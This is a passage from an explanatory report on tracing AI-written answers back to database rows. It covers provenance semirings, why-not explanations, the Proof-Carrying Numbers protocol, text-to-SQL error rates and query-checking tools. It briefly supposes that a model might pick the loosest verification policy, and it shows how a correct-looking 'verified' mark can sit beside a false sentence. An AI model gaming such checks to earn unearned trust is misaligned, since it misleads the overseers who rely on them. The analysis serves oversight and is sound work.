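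Boolean expressions satisfy all the laws if subtraction means "and not", though they do not keep counts. *SPARQLcirc* (2026), a system for querying graph data, records difference this way. Ashford's label is then "s1 and not (i1 or i2)", so an official can see that Ashford would join the list if the regulator deleted both failures. Bexley's label is s2, which does not mention the absence of a failure, although that absence is the reason Bexley is in the result.

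### A variable for each absent fact

Grädel and Tannen (2018), in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, fill this gap by giving absent facts their own variables. Their method covers all of first-order logic, which builds statements from facts using "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for every". Each fact $p$ has a dual, $\bar{p}$, which stands for the absence of $p$. The product $p \cdot \bar{p}$ is 0 because no valid derivation can use the same fact as both present and absent.

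To find the provenance of a statement, one first fixes a finite set of values that facts may contain, then pushes every "not" inwards until it applies only to single facts. For example, "there is no failure at Bexley" becomes "for every possible failure at Bexley, that failure is absent". Grädel and Tannen need this step because the provenance of a statement does not in general determine the provenance of its negation. "Or" and "there is" then become sums, and "and" and "for every" become products, with "there is" and "for every" ranging over all the values in the set.

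The fines in the regulator's database are 0, 300, 400, 500 and 600. Using only these, the provenance of "Bexley" is

$$s2 \cdot \bar{b}_{0} \cdot \bar{b}_{300} \cdot \bar{b}_{400} \cdot \bar{b}_{500} \cdot \bar{b}_{600}$$

where $\bar{b}_{400}$ means that Inspections has no row for a failed 2025 visit to Bexley with a fine of 400. Meaningless combinations, such as a fine of "Corby", get the value 1, which means that one accepts their absence without tracking it. If a failure with a fine of 400 turns up, $\bar{b}_{400}$ becomes 0 and so does the whole product. An ordinary polynomial can predict only the effect of deletions, but this one also covers additions, provided that someone has included them among the possible facts. A fine of 450 is not included.

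If some facts are still undecided, keeping both variables for each lets a single polynomial describe many possible databases. Grädel and Tannen show this with the statement that no point dominates the others in a network of three points and five possible links. Multiplying out the polynomial gives 48 terms. Eighteen are contradictory because they require some link to be both present and absent, and each of the remaining 30 represents a different proof. Grädel and Tannen give 34 because they overlook four of the contradictory terms. Choosing which links exist determines which of the proofs hold for that network.

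Absent facts can have confidence scores too. If each of the five absences above scores 0.9 and s2 scores 1, Bexley's product is about 0.59. Adding more possible fines to the list would lower the score further, even though nothing about Bexley had changed. Giving most absences a score of 1 would address this, but it amounts to assuming that the table is complete.

Negation also makes it harder to compare two queries. For lineage, the test in *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (2026) has to check every way of marking the facts a query could mention as present or absent.

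### Explaining a missing result

Why-not provenance explains why a result is missing. Lee and colleagues credit Chapman and Jagadish's *Why not?* (2009) with first stating the problem. Chapman and Jagadish explain a missing result by identifying the query step that removed it. Other researchers look for a change to the data that would make the result appear.

Both kinds of explanation can mislead. Suppose that Sites has lost its entry for Ashford, and an official asks why the North is no longer among the regions with a failure in 2025. A search for the responsible step begins with stored rows that could have led to "North", and only s2 is left. It joins with i3, Bexley's pass, and the condition on the result column then removes the pair. This explanation is true, but it misses the fault. A search for changes to the data finds the fault, since restoring Ashford's entry would bring back the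 North, but adding a failed inspection at Bexley would too. Each change adds one row, so the official can't tell which is right by picking the smallest. *The Complexity of Finding Missing Answer Repairs* (2026) shows that a smallest change can be found efficiently for a broad class of queries with limited negation.

Lee and colleagues treat a "why not" question as a "why" question about the negated query, and their system PUG lists every derivation that failed. One of their examples asks why no journey from Seattle to New York has exactly one change of train. The database mentions four cities, so there are four failed derivations, one for each possible stopping place. With two changes there would be sixteen. Because these lists grow so quickly, *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2019) summarises them. Not all working systems support why-not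 provenance yet. The *feature gap analysis* for ProvSQL, a planning document for this PostgreSQL provenance extension, lists it as missing and proposes using dual variables to add it.

### "Some", "all" and "none"

In Grädel and Tannen's rules a "some" statement is a sum, and one term that is not 0 is enough to make it true. An "all" or "none" statement is a product, which a single 0 makes false. An overseer therefore needs very different evidence for the two:

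| Statement about 2025 | Enough to prove it | Enough to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some northern site failed | s1 and i1 | every row, if the tables are complete |
| Bexley had no failure | every row, if the tables are complete | one failed visit to Bexley |
| Every failure led to a fine | every row, if the tables are complete | one failure without a fine |
| The North's fines came to exactly 1,000 | every row, if the tables are complete | one more fine in the North |

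The last statement is an "all" statement, though it is not worded like one. Rows s1, i1 and i2 prove that the North's fines came to at least 1,000, because a fine cannot be negative. "Exactly 1,000" adds that there were no other fines. Claims that use words such as "only", "highest" and "never" need the same kind of evidence, whether they describe a query result or appear in a summary.

A database can easily check every row, but a query cannot establish that the table includes everything that happened. Databases normally rely on the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact that is not in the table as false. If an inspector failed Bexley in December 2025 and never entered the visit, the query still returns Bexley as having no failed inspection that year. The result's provenance is correct for the stored data, but the result is false. Evidence that the table is complete has to come from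 elsewhere, perhaps from the inspectors' schedule of visits. Without that evidence, the regulator can safely publish only that its database records no failed inspection at Bexley in 2025.

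## Tying the words and numbers of an answer to source rows

A database can trace the North's total of 1,000 back to rows i1, i2 and s1, but that trace starts from a cell in the result table. The reader sees the sentence "the North was fined 1,000", which the language model wrote after the database had finished. To trace the sentence to those rows, the reader also needs a link from its words and digits to the right cell. The database definitions of provenance do not supply this link, because writing the sentence is not part of the query.

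### Turning provenance into a sentence

One way to tie an answer's words to source rows is to have ordinary software build the sentence from the provenance. *Provenance for Natural Language Queries* (Deutch, Frost and Gilad, 2017) does this for questions about a database of academic papers. One of its questions is "return the organization of authors who published papers in database conferences after 2005". A plain query would return only "TAU". The paper's system, NLProv, answers "TAU is the organization of Tova M. who published 'OASSIS...' in SIGMOD in 2014", where SIGMOD is a database conference.

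NLProv links words in the question to values in the data by joining two mappings. An existing program, NaLIR, parses the question into a tree that shows which words modify which, and translates the tree into a query. Deutch and colleagues changed NaLIR so that it saves which word became which variable. "Organization" became the variable for an organisation's name, "authors" the one for an author's name, and "2005" the one for the year of publication. When the query runs, a provenance engine records the value each variable takes in each derivation. Together the two mappings connect "organization" with TAU, "authors" with Tova M. and "2005" with 2014.

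Grammar rules then put the values into the question. "Authors" becomes "Tova M.", and "after 2005" becomes "in 2014" because the paper has an exact year. "Organization" stays, with "TAU is the" in front of it to show how TAU and Tova M. are related. So every name, title and year in the answer comes from the database. The connecting words, such as "who published", come from the question, and they are right only if the query correctly expresses the question's meaning.

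Most results have more than one derivation, and a separate sentence for each would be tedious to read. The provenance is still a sum of products, with values where the regulator's polynomials have row labels, so NLProv can shorten it by taking out common factors. Suppose someone asks the regulator's database for the regions of sites with fines for failed inspections in 2025. The provenance of "North" is then

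North·Ashford·400 + North·Ashford·600 = North·Ashford·(400 + 600)

The plus sign still separates alternatives and does not add up the fines. The right-hand side produces a sentence such as "North is the region of Ashford, with fines of 400 and 600".

The shortest version can be hard to read. In one small example, six derivations contain 30 values in total. Factorising can reduce this to 19, but only by putting some conferences before the authors, whereas the question mentions authors first. NLProv accepts only factorisations that nest their values in the order of the question, so here it uses one with 20. Finding the shortest acceptable version is coNP-hard, so the system uses a quick approximate method that factors out the most frequent values first. Deutch and colleagues also write out a possible sentence for the 19-value version. It is convoluted and gives the date of a 2006 paper as 2014,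 an error that software copying the values would not have made.

For long answers, NLProv can replace groups of values with counts and ranges. On the full database, its summarised answer about TAU gives 43 authors, 170 papers and 31 conferences between 2006 and 2015. These figures are exact because the software computes them from the provenance, but the reader can no longer see which papers they include.

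Fifteen people without database expertise tried the system. Each saw the answers to six prepared questions and could add one of their own, which gave 98 usable cases. They rated the answers from 1 to 5, and no rating was below 3:

| Type of answer | Relevant | Understandable | Detailed enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One derivation | 4.82 | 4.60 | not asked |
| Several derivations, factorised | 4.86 | 4.58 | 4.74 |
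| Several derivations, summarised | 4.88 | 4.82 | 4.82 |

The participants rated the summaries as more detailed than the factorised answers, although the summaries contain less detail. Deutch and colleagues think the clearer wording may explain this. The participants gave their opinions of the answers but did not have to find mistakes in them, so the study does not show whether the explanations help an overseer.

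NLProv also covers only conjunctive queries, so it can't handle the regulator's totals. Deutch and colleagues list totals among the open problems, because a sentence would need a concise way to describe what each row contributed. A language model can write fluently about the result of any query, but it does not record which word came from which cell.

### Pointers in place of numbers

The model can produce such a record as it writes. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, have the model write the name of a cell wherever it would otherwise write the value. For the regulator's result, the model's output could be:

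```
The North was fined {{ north.total_fine }} and the South {{ south.total_fine }}.
```

Software replaces each pointer with the contents of the cell, so the reader sees 1,000 and 500. Hovering over a number shows which cell it came from. If the database has kept provenance for its results, the reader can trace the number back to the source rows. The cell for the North's total links to (s1·i1)⊗400 + (s1·i2)⊗600, where s1, i1 and i2 identify the rows used.

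The model never writes a digit this way, so it cannot miscopy one, but it can still choose the wrong cell. Torroba Hennigen and two colleagues checked the pointers in summaries of 20 basketball games and found that 99.8% were right for GPT-3.5 and 99.5% for GPT-4. They also tested a program that searched finished text for each value in the data and linked whatever it found. Only 35% of its links were right for GPT-3.5 and 46% for GPT-4. The data for one game have more than 600 fields, many of which must contain the same small numbers. Even in the regulator's database, 500 is both the South's total and the fine in row i4, so software that adds links afterwards has to guess which one is meant.

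The same principle works at the level of single characters. The software in *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) fills placeholders in invented medical notes and records its position in the text just before and after it writes each value, so the source of those characters is certain. It also adjusts values to fit the grammar. For example, it changes the German surname "Fehling" to "Fehlings" where the sentence needs a genitive and an exact copy of the cell would be ungrammatical.

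Writing with pointers made the text somewhat worse for some tasks. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-4 gave an acceptable answer 94% of the time in plain text and 88% with pointers. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 94% to 66%, often because it wrote pointers that the software could not read. Both models are several generations old, and current ones very probably handle the notation better.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues then tested whether the links help people check a text. Sixty people recruited online each compared four basketball summaries with the game statistics, two with links and two without. On average, half of the summaries contained an error, which the researchers had introduced by swapping one pointer for another whose value differed by no more than 2. With links, people took an average of 1.98 minutes to decide whether a summary was correct, about 20% less than the 2.50 minutes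 they took without links. They were no better at spotting the errors with links, but they felt slightly more confident, at 4.63 on a five-point scale compared with 4.44.

This result is disappointing for accuracy, because links should expose errors like a swapped pointer. In one of the practice examples, the text said Stephen Curry scored 38 points, but hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage. The links usefully saved people from searching a large table, but greater confidence without greater accuracy is a risk for an overseer. The study used only five underlying summaries and did not test errors in the words around the numbers.

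The method's main weakness is the text around the pointers. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that this text may be wrong even when the pointer is correct. In some of the finance questions, GPT-3.5 pointed to the correct figure for every company and then named the wrong company as having the highest.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Pointers also don't help when a model ignores the notation and types a number as ordinary text. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a protocol for this case, developed at the World Bank for official statistics. The model writes the digits itself, and each time the system displays an answer, separate software compares them with the data before the reader sees them.

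First, the system turns the retrieved data into a list of claims. In the protocol, a claim is a data record with seven parts. It has an identifier, an indicator (what the number measures), an entity (whom or what it describes) and a time. The other three parts are the correct value, written $v^*$, its unit $u$, and a field $m$ for further information, such as the version of the dataset. For the regulator's result there would be two claims:

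| claim_id | indicator | entity | time | value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | total fine | North | 2025 | 1,000 |
| c2 | total fine | South | 2025 | 500 |

The regulator could use $m$ to store the provenance expression of each total, which would connect the claim to the source rows.

The model receives the claims along with an instruction to put every number from the data inside a tag that names its claim:

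```
The North was fined <claim id="c1">1,000</claim>.
```

Solatorio calls the tagged number a claim-bound token. A number without a tag is a bare number.

The verifier, a small program outside the model, then looks up the claim and compares its value with the number in the tag. Write $\hat{v}$ for the model's number after conversion to the claim's unit. A policy, Π, determines which kinds of match are acceptable:

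| Type of match | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\hat{v} = v^*$ | 1,000 for 1,000 |
| Rounded | $\hat{v}$ and $v^*$ are equal after rounding to $d$ decimal places | 6 for 5.7, with $d = 0$ |
| Alias | $\hat{v} \cdot s = v^*$ for some approved scale $s$ | "1K" for 1,000 |
| Tolerance | $\hat{v}$ is within a set distance of $v^*$, and the token includes a word such as "about" | "about 980" for 1,000, with a tolerance of 5% |

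An exact-match policy can flag correctly rounded figures. In Solatorio's demonstration, a chatbot gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69%, but the stored value is 5.69201612823412, so the reader sees a warning. The rounding rule can let wrong figures pass, because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. With $d = 0$, a model could write 6.4 for 5.7 and pass, since both round to 6. Requiring the displayed number to equal the rounded value of $v^*$ would prevent this.

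A token may specify its own policy, but a model free to choose might select the loosest one. *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, a World Bank blog post about the protocol, describes a version in which the policy comes with the data.

Finally, the display software marks a number "verified" if it matches its claim, shows a warning if a tagged number does not match, and adds nothing to an untagged number. The mark depends only on the comparison, so the model cannot get one by writing "verified" or a tick after a number. According to the World Bank's project page, models "cannot self-award trust". A tick typed as ordinary text could still appear on screen, so the software should remove such characters or use a mark that text cannot imitate.

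Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol. Three of them are important here:

- Soundness: if the software marks a number as verified, there is a claim $c$ in the list that the number matches under policy Π.
- Completeness: if a token names a claim and matches it under Π, the software marks it as verified.
- Fail-closed behaviour: if a number has no valid claim reference, names a claim that does not exist, or fails the comparison, the software treats it as unverified.

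The proofs take a sentence or two each because the theorems mostly restate how the verifier works. The theorems guarantee that tagging errors lead to a missing mark or a warning, never to a false match. The soundness theorem is slightly weaker than it should be because it requires only that some claim match. On a literal reading, the number 500 could be tagged c1 and pass because it matches c2. The sample code avoids this by looking up only the claim named in the tag.

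Solatorio presents no measurements with the theorems, writing only that "early experiments suggest" models tag numbers with "reasonable recall" and calling for further tests. The World Bank's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, which describes the open-source code, contains no results either. It is unknown how often models tag their numbers and whether readers make fewer mistakes with the marks.

### The right number for the wrong region

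Now suppose the model confuses the two regions and writes:

```
The North was fined <claim id="c2">500</claim>.
```

The North's fines came to 1,000, so the sentence is false. The verifier looks up c2, finds that it exists, and compares 500 with c2's value, which is also 500. The two values match under the strictest policy, so the software marks the number as verified.

The protocol has worked as specified. The completeness theorem even requires the mark, because the token refers to a claim and matches it. The claim includes the entity, South, but none of the four conditions uses the entity, and the verifier does not check the word "North" because it is outside the tag. The protocol can add digital signatures to protect claims from tampering, but they would not help here, since nobody has altered c2.

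The indicator and the time have no role in the comparison either. The unit matters only for converting the number, and the sample code does not store one. Other sentences about the regulator's data show how far the mark and the truth can diverge under the exact policy:

| Sentence | Claim in the tag | What the reader sees | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The North was fined 1,000 | c1 (North) | verified | yes |
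| The North was fined 500 | c2 (South) | verified | no |
| The North was fined 500 | c1 (North) | warning | no |
| The North was fined 500 | none | no mark | no |
| The North had 1,000 failed inspections | c1 (North) | verified | no |
| The North was fined 500 more than the South | c2 (South) | verified | yes |

The number in the last sentence matches its tag only because the difference between the regions happens to equal the South's total. It passes the check, but a reader who follows the link finds only that total, which does not support the comparison. A difference the model calculates itself has no claim of its own, and Solatorio leaves such derived values to future work. The regulator can avoid the problem by having the database compute the difference, which then becomes a claim like any other.

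To approve "the North was fined 500", the software would have to check that the subject of the sentence is the claim's entity, that "was fined" refers to the claim's indicator, and that the sentence and the claim cover the same period. It would also have to detect words such as "not", "only" and "more than", which can make a sentence false without changing its number or subject.

A simple partial remedy is to let software fill in the subject too. The model could write the region and the total as two pointers, and the software could require both to point to the same row of the result. This would catch the swapped regions, but it would also reject every legitimate comparison between regions, because those need two rows. A looser rule would let some swaps through again.

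Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, decide which claims the text may contain before the model writes anything. Their software builds a list of permitted statements from the statistical results. For each statement, it fixes the source, the numbers, the direction of the effect and how strong the wording may be. The software then writes the numbers, names and direction, and the model adds only the connecting prose.

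They compared this with other methods on summaries of clinical trials, using two recent models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One of the other methods resembles symbolic references, in that the model chooses which fields to report and software prints them. People then checked 120 summaries from each method to see whether an increase had become a decrease or the reverse:

| Method | Clear direction | Reversed | Share reversed |
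|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes freely | 117 | 14 | 12.0% |
| Model chooses fields, software prints them | 119 | 17 | 14.3% |
| Software fixes the statement first | 116 | 0 | 0% |

Having software print the fields did not reduce reversals. The zero in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the data already contained the correct direction and the software only copied it into the text. But the regulator's situation is the same, since the result table already pairs each region with its total.

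Fan and colleagues also describe a number that misleads even when it is attached to the right subject. A brain-scan study found 10,041 connections that differed between obese and normal-weight people, but only 8 remained after the analysis adjusted for body mass index, which defines the two groups. A system that checks numbers one at a time would accept an answer that gave the 10,041 without the 8. Their software puts both figures into a single statement, so the model cannot report one without the other.

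This approach is less flexible because someone has to define in advance, for each subject area, what kinds of statement a report may contain, which names it may use and which risks to look for. That is reasonable for a regulator that publishes the same report every month, but much less so for an assistant that answers whatever its users ask.

The finished sentence can also be checked as a whole. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) does this for statements that a model infers from a table, including ones with words such as "most" or "all". A language model writes a short Python program for each statement, and running the program shows whether the table supports it. For "the North was fined 500", the program would look up the North's total, find 1,000 and reject the sentence, whatever claim the tag named. This check is less certain than comparing two numbers because the model has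 to translate the sentence into code correctly.

### Unmarked numbers and overtrusted marks

The protocol covers only the numbers that the model tags. Solatorio warns that if the model leaves out many tags, readers who see the unmarked figures may conclude that the system is unreliable, even when every figure is right.

The opposite problem seems more serious. A wrong number gets a warning only if it has a tag; otherwise it gets no mark. In the Philippine example, an untagged 6.0% would therefore look less alarming than a correct 5.69% inside a tag. Readers are supposed to treat a missing mark as a sign of doubt, but they first have to notice that it is missing. Display software could make this easier by searching the text for digits and highlighting every number that has no tag.

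Even that would miss quantities written in words. If the model writes "the North was fined 1,000, three times as much as the South" when the true ratio is two, the 1,000 can still have a valid mark. The software would miss the error in "three times" because the phrase contains no digits.

A reader could easily take the mark after 1,000 to cover the whole sentence. Solatorio acknowledges that people may read the marks as a guarantee of general correctness, and says that developers must explain clearly what the marks cover. The documentation for the World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot*, which can use the protocol, introduces the marks under the heading "See which numbers you can trust". The text below the heading makes the narrower claim that a verified number came from a tool result the user can trace. But many people will remember the heading, which would be poor advice for someone looking at "the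 North was fined 500" with a mark beside the 500.

Automatic scoring can make the same mistake. Fan and colleagues describe a trial summary that reported a decrease as an increase. FActScore, a measure that splits a text into small facts and checks each against the source, gave the summary a perfect score of 1.00 because all its numbers appeared in the source.

A more informative mark would help with the regulator's case and take little work to add. The World Bank's software already includes tooltips, but a reader has to suspect an error before hovering over a number. If the display always printed the claim's entity, indicator and period next to the figure, the false sentence would read "the North was fined 500 (South, total fine, 2025)". An attentive reader would probably notice the error, although the software still would not detect it.

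## When the provenance is exact but the query is wrong

All the links described so far start from the result of a query, and the definitions of provenance don't cover whether that query matches the user's question. If a language model misreads the question and writes the wrong query, the database still returns a correct result for that query, with exact provenance.

### Two wrong queries

If the model omits the condition on the year from the regulator's query, the South's total is 800 instead of 500. The mistake is visible in the provenance, which includes row i5, dated 2024. Setting i5 to 0 in the full expression for the total, (s3·i4)⊗500 + (s3·i5)⊗300, leaves the correct answer, 500.

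Now suppose the model remembers the year but adds a condition that nobody asked for, perhaps left over from an earlier question about large fines:

```sql
WHERE Inspections.year = 2025 AND Inspections.result = 'fail'
  AND Inspections.fine > 450
```

This excludes Ashford's fine of 400, so the North's total falls from 1,000 to 600, and the lineage of that total is {s1, i2}. An official who checks these rows will find that Ashford is in the North and that i2 is a failed inspection from 2025 with a fine of 600. If they copy the two rows into an empty database and rerun the query, it returns 600 again. Both rows are correct and relevant. The error is that i1 is missing, and the lineage cannot contain it because the query did not use it.

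Lineage shows a reviewer the rows a query wrongly included, but not the rows it wrongly left out. A stray condition that excludes rows is visible in the SQL, so a reviewer who reads both has evidence of either error. The reviewer still needs the lineage because a forgotten condition leaves no trace in the SQL and shows up as extra rows in the lineage.

Two further mistakes complicate this a little:

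| Mistake | Total returned | Correct total | Lineage | Does the lineage look wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition on the year | South 800 | 500 | {s3, i4, i5} | yes, i5 is from 2024 |
| Stray condition, fine above 450 | North 600 | 1,000 | {s1, i2} | no |
| No condition on the result | North 1,000 | 1,000 | {s1, s2, i1, i2, i3} | yes, i3 is a pass |
| Second join to Inspections | North 2,000 | 1,000 | {s1, i1, i2} | no |

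The query without a condition on the result gets the right total only because Bexley's pass has a fine of 0. Comparing totals would miss the error, but checking the lineage would catch it, because the lineage includes Bexley's pass.

The second join was harmless when the query only listed regions. It pairs each of Ashford's failures with both of Ashford's inspections, so a sum counts every fine twice. The lineage is the same as for the correct query, but the full expression is (s1·i1² + s1·i1·i2)⊗400 + (s1·i1·i2 + s1·i2²)⊗600, with two terms in front of each fine where there should be one. A reader who knows what to look for can find the mistake in the how-provenance but not in the lineage.

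### Asking about a missing row

Why-not provenance can explain an omission once somebody has named it. If the official asks why i1 is not part of the North's total, the answer is that the condition on the fine excluded it. But they have to suspect that something is missing before they can ask. An official who remembers that Ashford failed twice might suspect it, but one responsible for thousands of inspections probably wouldn't, and 600 is a plausible total.

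Software could make this easier by listing near misses, meaning rows that failed exactly one of the query's conditions. For the query with the stray condition, the list contains only i1, because i3 and i5 each fail two conditions. In a real database the list could be very long, so it would be better to report a count for each condition, such as "the condition on fines excluded one failed inspection from 2025". An official would have a fair chance of noticing that. The method would not help if the model had chosen the wrong table, because the query would never have tested the missing rows against its conditions.

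### How often the query is wrong

On BIRD, the benchmark with 95 databases, the best system still gets about a fifth of the questions wrong. According to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, Google's specialised system Gemini-SQL2 led as of June 2026 with 80.04%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 with about 70.9%. BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* lists 92.96% for data engineers and database students.

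Accuracy is much lower on hard questions than on easy ones. *LuthorSQL* (2026), which describes a model that writes its query in a single pass, reports 68.03% overall accuracy on BIRD's hidden test set of 1,789 questions. The model got 77.24% of the simple questions right, but only 43.51% of the challenging ones.

Progress on Spider 2.0, a benchmark built from large company databases, has been much faster. Dave and colleagues note that in the original study an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.0% of its tasks. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 an agent named QUVI had reached 94.15% on Spider 2.0-Snow, the version that runs on the Snowflake database platform.

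These scores do not carry over reliably to other databases. Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas*, wrote 900 questions about one software company's data, where many columns contain lists or nested records. Their system, designed for such data, answered 91.7% correctly, and the next best answered 37.1%.

In *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, Zhang, Roy and Yang (2027) had GPT-6 Luna write queries for 305 questions about company databases, and 243 of the queries were wrong. Most of the questions came from BEAVER, a benchmark of enterprise data. The prompting method, DIN-SQL, dates from 2023, and a newer one would probably do better, but the result is still a reason not to assume a low error rate on an unfamiliar database.

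Familiar names may partly explain the high scores. Khoeurn and colleagues hid the real table and column names from an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it had to guess them from business terms. It still succeeded on 76.8% of 135 Spider 2.0 tasks. When the researchers replaced the real names with meaningless codes, leaving the data unchanged, the success rate fell to 22.2%. Most working systems can see the schema, so their success rates would not drop that much. But the experiment shows that the names in this benchmark are easy to guess, and a model may also have memorised them in training.

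### Faults in the benchmarks

A benchmark score measures agreement with a reference query that a person wrote, and that query can be wrong too. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples whose reference queries were public (62.8%). An AI agent ran test queries against each database and reported suspected errors, and human experts then decided which were real.

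A language model might make many kinds of mistakes, including those found in benchmark queries. One BIRD question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten. A Spider query swaps latitude and longitude. Four others join or unpack tables without removing the resulting duplicates, the same fault that doubled the North's fines. More than half of the flawed examples in each benchmark involved a misunderstanding of the data or the schema.

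To measure the effect, Jin and Zhu took 100 random BIRD examples, corrected the 48 that needed it, and reran 16 text-to-SQL systems. On average, the corrections turned 16.4 of a system's answers from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The old and new rankings had a correlation of only 0.32.

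A BIRD score is therefore a poor basis for choosing between systems. It also seems to understate what most of them can do, since 12 of the 16 improved. *LuthorSQL* reports a result that fits this. An agent using Claude Opus scored 80.17% on 348 questions that the developers had set aside for testing, but 97.36% on 227 new questions about recent databases, though the new questions may have been easier.

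The high scores on Spider 2.0-Snow are harder to interpret. If most of the reference queries were still wrong, a system could score 94% only by reproducing many of their mistakes. The benchmark's maintainers updated the queries in October 2025, after the version that Jin and Zhu examined, so the newer scores may be based on more accurate reference queries, though it is unclear how many errors remain.

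Comparing results also misses some errors in the queries being tested. In six of the 100 BIRD examples, Jin and Zhu had to change the database because a wrong query returned the right result on the existing data. The regulator's query without a condition on the result is another example, and a benchmark would mark it correct. Comparing its lineage with that of the reference query would reveal the error. The comparison would have to allow for harmless differences between equivalent queries, and it would be no more reliable than the reference query.

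### Methods that check the query

An overseer with a new question has no reference query. Several research groups have built tools for this situation. Most compare the SQL with the question without using the rows behind the result.

SQLens (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) collects warning signs from the database and from a language model. The database can reveal problems such as a condition that matches no rows, an unnecessary table in a join, or an abnormal result. The language model judges, for instance, whether a column name is ambiguous. Each sign is unreliable on its own, so SQLens uses their agreements and disagreements to estimate how far to trust each one, without needing examples labelled right or wrong. It then trains a classifier on these estimates.

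In one of their examples, the question asked how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch. The generated query looked for "jesenik" in lower case and for the gender "Female", which the database stores as "F". It returned 0, but the correct answer was 26. The database signs work well here because a condition that matches nothing is easy to detect. They would not detect the regulator's stray condition, because some fines are above 450 and match it.

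SQLens caught 48.74% of the wrong queries that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for BIRD from a basic prompt, while asking the model whether its query was right caught 10.02%. However, only 58.11% of the queries that SQLens flagged were wrong. When SQLens went on to repair queries, it fixed 66 and broke 16, whereas the model without SQLens's signs of error fixed 22 and broke 21. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and newer models may be better at judging their own queries.

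*TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on 67 features of a question and its query. Some are simple facts about the SQL, such as whether it contains a LIMIT. Others are a language model's judgments, such as whether the question is ambiguous or whether the query groups its results as requested. The paper uses "provenance" to mean the link from each feature to the evidence behind it, such as a clause in the query or a written explanation, rather than a link to source rows.

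TraceSQL judged 62.46% of 1,521 generated queries correctly. That is a weak result, because accepting every query would have scored 57%: the figures for the separate databases imply that 872 were right. Three of TraceSQL's most influential features were whether the query used DISTINCT, LIMIT or an aggregate. An overseer can trace a verdict back to such a feature, but a LIMIT gives little reason to think a particular query is wrong. TraceSQL also accepted only 60.17% of BIRD's own reference queries, though given what Jin and Zhu found, some of those rejections may have been right.

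Zhang, Roy and Yang's system DecoVal splits a long query into smaller blocks that together are equivalent to the original, including its mistakes. Each block comes with its own sub-question and a description of its inputs. The reviewer decides whether the SQL in each block answers its sub-question, and the query fails if any block fails.

A language model writes each block's sub-question from the user's question and the blocks that depend on that block. The model is not given the block's own SQL, so it can't just describe what the SQL does. In a longer query, the regulator's stray condition might be in a block whose sub-question is only about the failed inspections of 2025. The reviewer would then see a condition on fines beside a sub-question that does not mention them.

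Zhang and colleagues tested this in a small study of 20 students who knew SQL. Each judged one query as a whole and another in blocks. The students caught 10 of 11 errors with blocks and 4 of 11 without, and they accepted all the correct queries either way. They took longer to judge a wrong query in blocks, with a median of 931 seconds against 486, partly because they went on to check the remaining blocks after finding an error.

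Language models gained less. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the 305 queries that GPT-6 Luna had written:

| Method | Wrong queries caught, of 243 | Correct queries rejected, of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole query | 61 | 6 |
| As many judgements of the whole query as there are blocks | 83 | 6 |
| One judgement of each block | 97 | 8 |
| Test on invented data, whole query | 188 | 33 |
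| Test on invented data, each block | 220 | 46 |

Splitting the query raised the share of errors caught from 25.1% to 39.9%, and repeated judging accounts for only part of this gain (second row). Checking a query in blocks cost about $0.08, compared with $0.02 for checking it whole. Checking in blocks can also miss errors in how the steps fit together. In one query, a join kept unmatched rows and a later grouping turned them into extra results. Each step looked right on its own, and only judging the whole query caught the problem.

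In the tests on invented data, a language model writes an expected answer and a small database that should produce it, and then the query runs on that database. This is a promising way to find omissions because the tester knows every row. It would expose the stray condition if the invented data included a failure with a fine of 450 or less. But the method currently rejects more than half of correct queries, and nearly three quarters when it tests each block.

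### Tracing a query with how-provenance

Of these tools, only the debugger I-Rex (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses row provenance. It is designed to show people how a query reached its result, and displays the query as a series of tables, starting with the inputs, then the rows that remain after the join and conditions, the groups, and the output. When a user selects an output row, I-Rex highlights the rows at every earlier stage that contributed to it. I-Rex defines these links with how-provenance and computes them only for the part on display, so it also works on large databases.

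In their example, a query estimates the weekly revenue of several bars, assuming that customers buy every beer that they like or that costs $2 or less. The figure for one bar looks too high. The user selects it and sees four combinations of a beer and a customer. In one of them, Ben spends 16 on a beer that he doesn't like and that costs more than $2. The user then opens the part of the query that checks what Ben likes, and finds that it tests whether he likes any beer at all.

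This is how an official would find that i5 contributed to the South's 800. I-Rex can also start from an input row. If the official selects s1 and i1, it shows how the query evaluates each condition for them, and the condition on fines is false. This is in effect a why-not explanation, but the official has to pick i1 first. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that I-Rex does not suggest where to look.

They tested it on 140 students in a database course, each of whom had two faulty queries to debug. The students could use I-Rex only on their second query, and 75 of them chose to:

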